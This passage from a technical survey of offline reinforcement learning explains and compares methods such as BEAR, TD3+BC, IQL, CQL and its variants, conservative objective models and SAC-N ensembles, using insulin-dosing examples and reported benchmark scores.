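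average similarity among the data's actions + average similarity among the policy's actions − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

The actor maximises the lowest of the Q-estimates while keeping the average distance below 0.05. A multiplier enforces this limit by increasing the penalty on distance while the policy exceeds the limit. For the Bellman target, the algorithm draws several actions from the actor in the next state, values each with extra weight on low Q-estimates, and uses the highest value. The final policy also draws several actions and executes the one with the highest Q-value.

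With unlimited samples, MMD compares whole distributions. Kumar and colleagues report that with only a few, it behaves roughly like a distance to a uniform distribution over the data's support, and that four or five samples worked slightly better than larger numbers. But the approximation is loose. Four draws from the clinicians' behaviour would miss the 5% dose 81% of the time, and a policy that always gave that dose could then look far from the data.

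In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ on data from partly trained policies, where BCQ often did no better than behavioural cloning. BCQ also did poorly on data from random policies. An unconstrained learner often did well on random-policy data but failed on data from near-optimal policies, while BEAR learned from both. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with a KL constraint, performance remained good on data from near-optimal policies but fell on data from partly trained ones, even after they tuned the KL version by hand.

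That comparison favours a looser constraint, but it does not show that sampled MMD is a dependable one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that performance sometimes declined in long training runs, and leave reliable support matching in high-dimensional action spaces as an open problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) later reported that BEAR scored 0 on all three datasets of a simulated kitchen task, while behavioural cloning scored between 38 and 65.

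### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with both the generative model and the sampled distance. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that builds its targets from the lower of two value estimates, and left its critic unchanged. For each recorded state s and action a, the actor π maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises departures from the recorded action. The method also rescales every feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It trains one network that gives a single action for each state.

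The balance between the two terms would change with the size of the rewards, so λ corrects for it:

λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over a batch of records), with α = 2.5.

If the average is 50, λ is 0.05. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the recorded action is 0.2, moving to 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16, so the actor gains only if the Q-value rises by more than 3.2. If every reward were ten times larger, λ would be ten times smaller and the trade-off would stay the same. But the penalty for a single action dimension is at most 4, so at this λ an overestimate of more than 80 could outweigh it.

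The squared penalty also works poorly when the data contain distinct habits. If half the clinicians give 5 units in some state and the other half give 15, the average penalty is lowest at 10 units, a dose nobody gave. The imitation term can therefore pull the policy outside the data's support.

On 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, TD3+BC scored 979 in total, against 975 for the best competitor and 595 for behavioural cloning. Training took 39 minutes, less than half the competitor's time. Any α from 2 to 3 gave about the same results, while α = 1 (more imitation) or α = 4 (more reinforcement learning) reduced performance on some tasks. In some episodes the trained policies did far worse than their average, which Fujimoto and Gu attribute to unfamiliar states met at deployment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the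 method as a simple and strong baseline.

### Implicit Q-learning

TD3+BC's critic still evaluates the actor's choice in the next state, which may be an action absent from the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues designed implicit Q-learning (IQL) to avoid this. Updating the critic with the next recorded action would also avoid it, but the critic would then estimate the value of the behaviour policy, which averages over good and bad actions. IQL instead uses an expectile to approximate the value of the best recorded actions.

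The τ-expectile of a set of values is the number m with the smallest average squared error when values above m have weight τ and values below m have weight 1 − τ. It is the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. Suppose the best dose has a Q-value of 80 and clinicians give it 5% of the time, while every other dose they give has a Q-value of 60. The mean is 61, and the expectile is 62.2 at τ = 0.7, 66.4 at τ = 0.9 and 76.8 at τ = 0.99. So a rare good action has limited influence on the estimate unless τ is very close to 1, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that a high τ makes the optimisation harder.

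From the same records as the other methods, IQL trains three functions:

1. V(s), the value of a state, moves towards the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions.
2. Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′).
3. The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions.

IQL learns a separate function V because an expectile of the full target, r + γQ(s′, a′), would favour an action that once happened to lead to a good state. IQL takes the expectile over actions only, and its second step averages over their outcomes. Because states rarely recur exactly, V depends on the network generalising between similar ones.

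The method outputs the policy from the third step, which Kostrikov and colleagues describe as having an implicit distribution constraint. Suppose the dose given 5% of the time in the data is worth 1 more than the others. A fully flexible policy would give it 8% of the time at β = 0.5, 51% at β = 3 and more than 99% at β = 10. Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for kitchen and robot-hand tasks, 3 for locomotion and 10 for mazes.

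IQL also stood out on the maze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no near-optimal runs, so a learner must join useful parts of several poor ones. Across six maze datasets, IQL scored 378 out of a possible 600, TD3+BC 164 and behavioural cloning 100. TD3+BC scored close to 0 in the two largest mazes. On nine locomotion datasets, which contain many near-optimal runs, IQL and TD3+BC scored almost the same, at 692 and 677.

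### When the model of the behaviour policy is wrong

Many of these methods compare the new policy with a learned estimate of the behaviour policy, and that estimate can be wrong away from the data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in agents that learn online with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations. KL penalties on language models have the same form.

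The reference policy gives a normal distribution over actions in each state, with a mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ computed by a neural network. σ₀ should be large in unfamiliar states, where the penalty should be weak because the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ instead collapsed towards zero in states away from the demonstrations, which were the only data used to fit the network.

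If the new policy has mean μ and the same standard deviation, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

When the means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats at a variance (σ₀²) of 0.25, 12.5 nats at 0.01, and 125 nats at 0.001. The penalty's contribution to the training gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². The penalty therefore pushes the agent hardest to copy the reference policy in states where that policy may be worthless as a guide.

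To test the effect of variance alone, Rudner and colleagues gave the reference policy a fixed mean that achieves 60% of optimal performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and gradients grew sharply, training became unstable and returns dropped. At even smaller values, the gradients caused numerical overflow.

A second experiment used a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. The reference policies all had the same mean, which on its own succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variances. With variances from standard neural-network methods, including ensembles, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. With the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, they reached nearly 100% success.

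The neural-network variances in these experiments had a floor of about 0.01, which prevented complete collapse but was not enough. A floor limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a bad mean in unfamiliar states unless the variance rises there. On one task with 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process took 47 seconds per training epoch, compared with 12 for a neural network.

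An agent that learns online visits states outside the demonstrations and incurs the penalty there. An offline learner usually evaluates its constraint only in recorded states, where the fitted policy should be more accurate, so it may suffer less from variance collapse. Variance collapse can still affect it where records are sparse, and BCQ can choose poor actions even in recorded states if its generative model fits the data badly.

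### Recent comparisons

Recent benchmarks rarely include all four designs. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with 17 others but omits BCQ and BEAR, and it includes TD3+BC only on D4RL. In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) consider the standard D4RL tasks saturated and rely mainly on OGBench, a newer and harder collection of simulated robot tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) originally built OGBench for learning to reach arbitrary goals, with 85 datasets. In its reward-based version, the reward is minus the number of subtasks that remain (*Q-Flow*, 2026).

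Flow Q-learning (FQL) is designed to avoid averaging between distinct habits. It first trains a generative model only to imitate the data, turning random noise into actions in several small steps. A second network maximises the Q-value, with a penalty for straying from the action that the generative model would produce from the same noise. If clinicians give either 5 or 15 units, some noise values lead to 5 and others to 15, so the penalty no longer favours 10.

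The table gives success rates in percent from Park and colleagues' comparison. ReBRAC belongs to the same family as TD3+BC. The last row averages all ten groups of OGBench tasks that use state measurements instead of images.

| Task group | Behavioural cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 |
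| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 2 | 33 | 22 | 58 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 5 | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 |
| Average of all ten groups | 3 | 23 | 31 | 44 |

Park and colleagues tuned each baseline separately with a similar budget, used eight random seeds, and evaluated after a fixed number of training steps so that no method could benefit from being scored at its best checkpoint. FQL is their own method, and the weight on its imitation term needed tuning for each environment, which may be impossible without live trials. On the older D4RL mazes, ReBRAC averaged 78 and IQL 57, so adding an imitation term does not necessarily lead to maze scores as poor as TD3+BC's.

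The same experiments suggest that IQL's performance is limited by its final step, policy extraction, which turns the learned Q-function into a policy. When Park and colleagues replaced FQL's extraction step with weighted imitation like IQL's, while keeping the architecture and implementation the same, the average over the ten groups fell from 44 to 16. A related method that draws candidate actions from an imitation model and picks the one with the highest Q-value, much as BCQ does, averaged 30. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) had similarly found that the choice of extraction method, and how well the policy generalises at test time, often limit performance more than the quality of the value estimates does.

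Newer methods have overtaken FQL on some tasks. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 68 for its own method on six selected OGBench tasks, against 47 for FQL. But simpler methods can still compete. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) reports final-step results over eight seeds, in which ReBRAC nearly matched the paper's new method on one large-maze task (93 against 94), matched it on another (88 each), and trailed it on a third (75 against 94). IQL scored 51, 40 and 72 on the same three tasks.

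## Training the model to score unsupported inputs lower

A policy constraint keeps the policy from using a false value for a 60-unit dose but leaves that value in the Q-function. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead trains the Q-function to give low values to actions that the data do not support, so that the policy can maximise the Q-function freely (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The same idea works for one-step problems, such as designing a protein from logged experiments, where a model predicts each design's score directly.

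### The loss and its exact solution

Ordinary training moves each Q-value towards its Bellman target. CQL minimises a loss with an extra term:

α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

All the averages use states from the dataset. The first part of the loss gets smaller as the values of the policy's actions fall and those of the recorded actions rise. The second part is the usual squared error on recorded steps, and α sets the balance between them.

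When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the solution takes two lines. For a given state, let π(a) be the probability that the policy in training picks action a, and let β(a) be that action's share of the records. The part of the loss that involves Q(s, a) is then

α(π(a) − β(a)) Q(s, a) + ½ β(a)(Q(s, a) − target)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α(π(a)/β(a) − 1).

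Suppose clinicians give a standard dose 90% of the time and a higher dose 10% of the time, while the policy gives each half the time, and α is 1. The estimate for the standard dose is then 0.44 above its target (0.5/0.9 − 1 = −0.44), and the estimate for the higher dose is 4 below its target (0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4). This lowers the policy's average estimate by 1.78. The average weighted by how often clinicians give each dose doesn't change, because the increase of 0.9 × 0.44 offsets the decrease of 0.1 × 4.

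### What the theorem bounds

Kumar and colleagues prove that the average estimate over the policy's actions does not exceed the policy's true value in any recorded state. If the targets are exact, any positive α is enough. With a finite dataset, α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, and the bound holds with high probability.

The theorem bounds the policy's overall value, so CQL can still overestimate individual actions. Suppose the correct targets are 10 for the standard dose and 12 for the higher one, and CQL estimates them at 10.44 and 8. A policy that chooses each dose half the time has a true value of 11 and an estimated value of 9.22, so the theorem holds even though the estimate for the standard dose is too high. The estimates also reverse the ranking, placing the better dose 2.44 below the standard one.

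A simpler version of the loss leaves out the average over recorded actions. It lowers the two estimates by 0.56 and 5, which gives a lower bound for every action but reduces the policy's average by 2.78. This reduction is exactly α larger than CQL's in each update, and bootstrapping multiplies the difference. If every state were like this one, at a discount of 0.99 the policy's estimated value would settle 178 too low under CQL and 278 too low under the simpler version. True values in the insulin problem lie between 0 and 100, so an α of 1 would be far too strong.

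### Why CQL penalises rare good actions most

The reduction depends on the ratio of π(a) to β(a), so it grows as the policy gives more probability to an action that is rare in the data. If the policy in the example switches entirely to the higher dose, the reduction for that dose rises from 4 to 9. For a policy that always gives the same dose, the reduction is 19 if that dose appears in 5% of the records and 0.67 if it appears in 60%.

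The ratio also doesn't depend on the number of records. If a dose appears in 5% of a million records of one state, it has been tried 50,000 times, which is ample evidence of its effect. For a fixed α, CQL still lowers the dose's estimated value as much as if it had been tried five times in a hundred records. Under the theorem, α can shrink as the data grow, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, but all states and actions share the same α.

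CQL behaves much like a distribution constraint. The drop in the policy's average value, 1.78 in the example, is α times the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues show that the policy with the highest CQL value maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty proportional to this divergence. For a single decision with α = 1, the best policy would give a higher dose worth 2 more than the standard one only 19% of the time. It would give the higher dose every time only if that dose were worth at least 20 more.

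A policy learned this way can't do much worse than the behaviour policy if the data are plentiful. Kumar and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records for each state grows, minus the policy's improvement over the behaviour policy on the data.

### Actions with no records

The exact solution divides by β(a), so it does not apply to an action that never appears in the data. When Q-values are stored in a table, such an action has no squared-error term, so lowering its estimate always reduces the loss and the estimate has no lower bound. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming that every action appears in every recorded state. They also note that an implementation can clip Q-values to a fixed range.

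In a neural network, the estimate for 60 units shares parameters with the estimates for recorded doses, so lowering it usually changes them too. How far it falls depends on how the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues extend their proof to linear models and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but leave deep networks in general to future work. The penalty's effect on rare actions can be worked out from the table, but experiments are needed to find its effect on actions absent from the data.

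The version of CQL used in most of the experiments also replaces the average over the policy's actions with

ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. This is a smooth approximation to the highest Q-value in the state. For values of 10 and 12 it is 12.13, and its gradient puts a weight of 0.88 on the action valued at 12 and 0.12 on the other. Training therefore pushes hardest on whichever action currently looks best, which is also the action a maximising policy would choose.

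Each round of training updates the Q-function with this loss and then moves the policy towards higher Q-values. The bound requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues give the policy a learning rate three to ten times lower than the Q-function's. The method adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and, unlike BCQ, needs no model of the behaviour policy.

### How CQL performed in its original tests

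On D4RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on locomotion data from a single policy. Its advantage was much larger on data from several policies. On data from both a random policy and an expert, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on three simulated robots, while the best competing scores were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. Kumar and colleagues argue that many policy-constraint methods depend on a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to fit when the data come from several sources.

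In the medium-sized mazes, CQL scored 61 and 54 on two datasets where no competitor scored above 8. In the large mazes, it scored 16 and 15, and the others scored 0. The results were more mixed on tasks for a simulated robot hand. Trained on human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, two versions of CQL scored 37.5 and 55.8, against 34.4 for behavioural cloning. When the data also included runs of an imitation policy, behavioural cloning scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3. None of the methods learned to move an object to a target position.

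In another experiment, which used five Atari games and the records of an agent that had trained online, CQL's advantage was larger when there was less data. With a random 1% of the records, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the best competitor scored 384. On Breakout the scores were 61 and 11. With 10% of the records, CQL still led on three games but trailed a competitor on Seaquest (3,674 against 3,937) and Asterix (156 against 189).

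Kumar and colleagues also checked the lower bound by comparing predicted values with actual returns on three datasets for the hopping robot. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7. Predictions from the simpler loss were too low by 151, 23 and 157, which agrees with the theory that it is more conservative than necessary. Predictions from BEAR, the policy-constraint method, were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4, and taking the minimum of up to 20 networks overstated the value by thousands or more. These figures are averages over recorded states, so they test the quantity that the theorem bounds, not the estimates for individual actions.

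A further comparison with BEAR shows why constraining the policy may not be enough. On expert data for the same robot, Kumar and colleagues compared the Q-values of recorded actions with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. Under BEAR, the highest random-action value exceeded the recorded actions' values, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. The recorded actions generally kept the higher values under CQL. BEAR's policy constraint had left falsely high values in the Q-function, and these may have helped to make the policy worse later in training.

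### Removing the sharp drop at the edge of the data

Researchers later developed several methods to keep CQL's protection while penalising less. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that value penalties make the Q-function drop sharply at the boundary of the data's support. Because a neural network generalises between nearby inputs, this drop can also distort estimates inside the support.

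Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ) gives each unsupported action its own target, which in the ideal version is slightly below the value of the best supported action in the same state. If the best supported dose is worth 80, the target for an unsupported dose of 60 units might be 79.9. That can greatly overestimate the unsupported dose's true value, but a policy that picks the highest-valued action will still choose the supported dose. MCQ thus gives up the lower bound on true value and only keeps the best supported action ranked above the unsupported ones.

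In practice, nobody knows the support exactly, so MCQ fits a generative model to the recorded actions, as BCQ does. Training then combines two errors:

1. For recorded actions, the usual squared distance from the Bellman target, with weight λ.
2. For actions drawn from the current policy, the squared distance from a substitute target, with weight 1 − λ. The substitute is the highest Q-value among N actions drawn from the generative model, with N = 10 by default.

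Some of the policy's actions may be supported by the data. The second error then pulls their estimates towards the best supported value, regardless of their true value, and the first error has to counteract it. This is one reason to use a large λ. Lyu and colleagues found that λ values from 0.7 to just below 1 generally worked, while Q-values collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3.

They also prove a limit on how far the substitute target can exceed the best supported value:

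(1 − (1 − 2ε)^N) × maximum reward / (1 − γ),

where ε bounds the error of the generative model, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true behaviour policy assign to any set of actions. If ε is 0.01, N is 10, the maximum reward is 1 and the discount is 0.99, this excess can be as large as 18.3, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100. Lyu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no erroneous overestimation will occur, but that is true only if the generative model is very accurate. They did not observe overestimation in their own tests, which covered two datasets.

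Across 15 locomotion datasets with four random seeds, MCQ averaged 79.2, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL. The improvement came from lower-quality data. On random data for the hopping robot, MCQ scored 31.8 and CQL 7.9, while on expert data for a running robot, MCQ scored 96.2 and CQL 96.3. Lyu and colleagues tuned λ for each task. They also report that MCQ adapts better than the other methods once online training starts.

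### Penalising only where coverage is poor

CQL lowers the value of any action that the policy chooses more often than the behaviour policy did, even if the data contain plenty of examples of it. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a pendulum task with a single action between −2 and 2. The data covered the whole range evenly, and the policy being evaluated nearly always chose actions close to 0. Although the data included many such actions, CQL substantially underestimated their values, and the bias grew with α.

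Setting α to zero is not a solution, because other states need the penalty. In another of their cases, the recorded actions formed two clusters around −1 and 1, and the policy again chose actions near 0, where there were few records. Exclusively penalised Q-learning (EPQ) therefore multiplies CQL's penalty by a factor for each state. For every action, EPQ calculates

min(1, threshold / β(a)),

and then averages the result over the policy's actions.

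With the two insulin doses and a threshold of 0.05, this gives 0.056 for the standard dose and 0.5 for the higher one. The policy chooses them equally often, so the factor is their average, 0.28. The estimate for the standard dose rises by 0.12 instead of 0.44, and that for the higher dose falls by 1.11 instead of 4. The policy's average estimate falls by 0.49 instead of 1.78. If the policy chose only actions with probabilities below 0.05, the factor would be 1 and the full penalty would apply.

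This factor addresses the second complaint about CQL, that a fixed α ignores the amount of data. A user with more records can set a lower threshold. EPQ also gives recorded actions with high Q-values more weight in training. A policy that moves towards those actions is then closer to the reweighted data and gets a smaller penalty.

The table gives total scores from Yeom and colleagues, with expert performance worth about 100 on each dataset.

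| Task group | Behavioural cloning | CQL | IQL | MCQ | EPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 18 datasets | 929 | 1,326 | 1,319 | 1,475 | 1,537 |
| Robot hand, 8 datasets | 105 | 94 | 118 | 123 | 222 |
| Mazes, 6 datasets | 100 | 315 | 378 | 278 | 426 |

MCQ's advantage over CQL does not extend to the mazes. In one of the large mazes, MCQ scored 2.5 and CQL scored 35.0. EPQ leads in all three groups, but about three quarters of its gain over CQL on the robot hand comes from the two pen datasets. The EPQ scores also come from the best settings found for each task, and choosing those settings by score requires trials in the environment. However, Yeom and colleagues found that performance changed little with the threshold on the three datasets they examined.

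The CQL scores are uncertain too. Yeom and colleagues describe CQL's results as hard to reproduce and take the figures in the table from another group's runs. On the robot hand, the original CQL scores total 117, above behavioural cloning, while the reproduced scores total 94, below it. On one hopping-robot dataset, the original score was 48.6 and the reproduced score was 95.0. Some of these differences may come from changes to the benchmark, since Lyu and colleagues note that the original CQL locomotion scores came from an earlier version of the datasets.

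### Trusting the network close to the data

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that neural networks interpolate between data points much better than they extrapolate beyond them. For example, records of 8-unit and 12-unit doses in some state are probably enough to estimate the effect of 10 units. The method, SCQ, therefore penalises an action only if it is at least δ away from the nearest action recorded in the same state. With δ = 5, SCQ penalises the 60-unit dose but not the 10-unit dose.

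Searching the records for the nearest action is impractical when states rarely repeat, so SCQ trains a network to reconstruct recorded actions and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that an action is far from them. It sets the threshold δ to the average error on the dataset. Unless all the errors are equal, some recorded actions will have errors above δ, so the boundary is rough.

Shimizu and colleagues prove that SCQ's estimate for each action is at most ε above its true value. But they assume that the estimates for all actions near the data are already accurate to within ε, and a user would mainly want to know whether they are. For linear models, they also prove that for any strength of CQL, some strength of SCQ gives value estimates that are at least as high and still do not exceed the true values. They report that SCQ outperformed earlier methods on D4RL.

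SCQ and EPQ can treat an action that lies between recorded ones differently. If half the clinicians give 5 units and half give 15, EPQ penalises a policy that gives 10 units because that dose is rare. SCQ would not lower the network's estimate for that dose if δ were larger than 5. Interpolation is sensible when the effect changes smoothly with the dose, but less so when an action between two good ones is bad, as when drivers pass an obstacle on either side and steering straight would hit it.

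All three variants need a model of the behaviour policy or of the recorded actions, a requirement CQL was designed to avoid. Errors in that model affect which actions the methods penalise or which targets they assign. The benchmark gains suggest that this trade-off is often worthwhile on simulated robots, but they depend on settings that the user must choose.

### Designing from logged experiments

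Offline model-based optimisation uses logged examples to design things such as molecules, proteins or robot bodies. Each example contains a design x and its measured score y. The task involves a single choice, so there is no next state and no bootstrapping. The learned model, f(x), predicts a design's score.

Selection alone can cause problems here. If the model is differentiable, a common search method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes a small change to the design in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. The number of possible designs is enormous, and most are useless. For example, a random string of amino acids is unlikely to fold into a working protein.

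Many earlier methods restrict the search with a generative model of plausible designs, much as BCQ restricts actions. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, apply the idea behind CQL instead. Training a conservative objective model (COM) repeats these steps:

1. Take a logged design and its measured score.
2. Starting from that design, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model to find a design that the model may overrate.
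3. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for the design it has just found, to raise its prediction for the logged design, and to fit the measured score.

The loss has the same form as CQL's:

α × (average f over found designs − average f over logged designs) + ½ × average of (f(x) − y)².

Suppose a logged design has a score of 1.0, and the search moves from it to a design with a predicted score of 3.0 and a true score of 0.2. The next update lowers the model's prediction for that design. The search then runs again on the updated model and may find another design that the model overrates.

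After training, a final search starts from the best logged design and takes 50 steps. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps as in the inner search so that the final search stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

The right α depends on the scale of the scores, so the method standardises them to a standard deviation of 1 and adjusts α automatically to keep the average prediction for found designs at most τ above the average for logged ones. The limit τ is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for sequences. It applies to real improvements as well as false ones. If the inner search reliably found continuous designs that were truly three standard deviations better, the model would still have to predict an average gain of no more than 0.5.

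### Benchmark results for conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems. The tasks ranged from designing eight-letter DNA sequences to choosing the 5,126 weights of a controller for the hopping robot from only 3,200 logged examples. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged mainly by the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials.

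COMs were best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on four of the seven tasks. Their normalised score averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the best competitor, which used gradient ascent on the average prediction of several models, and 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary model. On the hopping controller task, COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as the next best method.

Without the penalty, the search can produce designs worse than the best one in the dataset. On a task to design the body of a four-legged robot, the best logged design scored 0.565, while the best of the 128 designs from plain gradient ascent scored 0.293. On two tasks for which Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score during the search, plain gradient ascent scored well for a while and then declined, while COMs stayed high. An offline user has no true scores to help decide when to stop, so this stability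 may matter more than the peak score.

But the penalty does not always help. On the eight-letter DNA task, plain gradient ascent scored 0.977 and COMs scored 0.945, both far above the best logged design at 0.439. Only 65,536 sequences of that length are possible, so an ordinary model may be accurate enough across all of them.

The best of 128 designs is also a generous measure. To find out which design is best, someone has to build and test all 128. Trabucco and colleagues defend this as normal practice, and a laboratory that can test a batch may agree. For a user who can build only one aircraft, the median design is more informative:

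| Task | Best logged design | Median COM design | Median design from plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.476 |
| Body of a four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.134 |
| Body of a second four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.509 |
| Controller for the hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.092 |

The median COM design was worse than the best logged design on three of these four tasks and about equal to it on the fourth, but it was much better than the median design from plain gradient ascent on all three robot tasks. Conservative training therefore helped, but a user who could test only one design would usually have done at least as well by reusing the best logged one.

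Some of the benchmark's "true" scores are themselves predictions, made by a random forest fitted to data for the superconductors and by neural networks for a fluorescent protein and a longer DNA sequence. A design far from the data can therefore exploit errors in the model that scores it as well as in the model used to find it. Plain gradient ascent had the better median score on superconductors, but the benchmark score does not show whether the penalty ruled out good materials or the unpenalised search exploited errors in the random forest.

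### How a conservative score can still mislead

The penalty acts directly on the designs that the inner search finds, and it affects others only through the network's generalisation. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and certain smoothness assumptions hold, the average prediction for the designs that the search finds does not exceed their average true score. Some of those designs can still be overrated, because the bound applies only to the average. The bound for the final design has an extra term that grows with its distance from the designs found in training.

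Changing the search method can therefore remove much of the protection. A genetic algorithm, which combines parts of different designs, or a gradient search from random starting points may reach peaks that 50 steps from a logged design never reached. COMs remain stable over longer searches, which is reassuring, but those searches are of the same kind used in training. A user who switches to a stronger optimiser should retrain the model with that optimiser in the inner loop.

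A model's predicted scores can also all be too low and still rank designs wrongly. Suppose a logged design has a true score of 1.00 and a predicted score of 0.90. Two new designs, B and C, have true scores of 1.40 and 0.95 and predicted scores of 0.70 and 0.93. Every prediction is a valid lower bound, but the search picks C, which is worse than the logged design, and misses B. Subtracting the same amount from all three predictions would not change the choice.

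A lower bound leads to good choices only if it is reasonably tight for good designs, as in the comparison of options A and B. COMs provide no direct measure of how tight their predictions are. The loss raises predictions at logged designs and lowers them at the designs the search finds, so the model's slope may reflect distance from the data more than quality. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a large enough α prevents the search from leaving the data.

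Training a model to compare pairs of designs would target the ranking directly, much as Hanneke and colleagues' procedure does for candidate responses. This would remove errors that come only from fitting absolute scores. But if both designs in a pair lie far from the data, the model is still extrapolating, and a search through enough pairs will find some that it gets wrong.

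## Using ensemble disagreement to detect ignorance

Conservative Q-learning and conservative objective models lower the scores of actions or designs that the policy or search selects more often than they appear in the data, even if those scores are accurate. An ensemble makes it possible to lower mainly the uncertain scores. It consists of several models trained on the same task, usually neural networks with different random initial weights. Training brings their predictions together on the recorded examples but does not force them to agree elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

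### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Suppose ten networks estimate the value of two insulin doses. For a familiar dose of 10 units, their estimates average 60 with a standard deviation of 2. For an unfamiliar dose of 60 units, they average 80 with a standard deviation of 20. A common rule scores each dose by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1.54, the scores are 56.9 and 49.2, so the rule chooses the familiar dose.

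Another rule takes the lowest of the ten estimates. If the networks' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the two rules give similar results. The optimiser's curse is the reverse effect, in which the highest of ten scores lies equally far above the mean. The minimum falls as networks are added, from 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two networks to 2.25 with fifty and 3.04 with five hundred.

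The minimum of the ten estimates can still be higher than the true value. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten estimates will be too high for an average of one in 1,024 unfamiliar options. A search through about 710 such options therefore has an even chance of finding at least one whose minimum estimate is too high.

### SAC-N and the need for diversity

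*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) applies the ensemble minimum to soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that gives its actor a bonus for varied behaviour. SAC normally trains two Q-networks and builds its targets from the lower estimate. SAC-N trains N of them. For each record, it draws an action from the actor in the next state, values it with all N networks, and uses the lowest value in a target that all the networks share. The actor then learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high. The method needs no model of the behaviour policy, and the actor can choose actions that are not in the data if the networks agree on their values.

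On 18 locomotion datasets from D4RL, SAC with two networks scored 16.2 on average, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. On mediocre data for the hopping robot, SAC-N scored 100.3 and CQL 61.9. But SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks for most of the hopping robot's datasets. That may be why Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum of the networks' estimates still overstated values by thousands when they tried up to 20 networks on the same robot. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

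An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates have similar slopes. Suppose every network values a recorded dose of 10 units at 60. If their slopes there all lie between 1.9 and 2.1 per unit, a straight-line extrapolation to 20 units gives values between 79 and 81. Even the lowest is above 60, so the policy moves to 20 units whether or not the rise is real. If the slopes range from −1 to 5, the extrapolated values range from 50 to 110. The lowest is now below 60, so the policy stays at 10 units.

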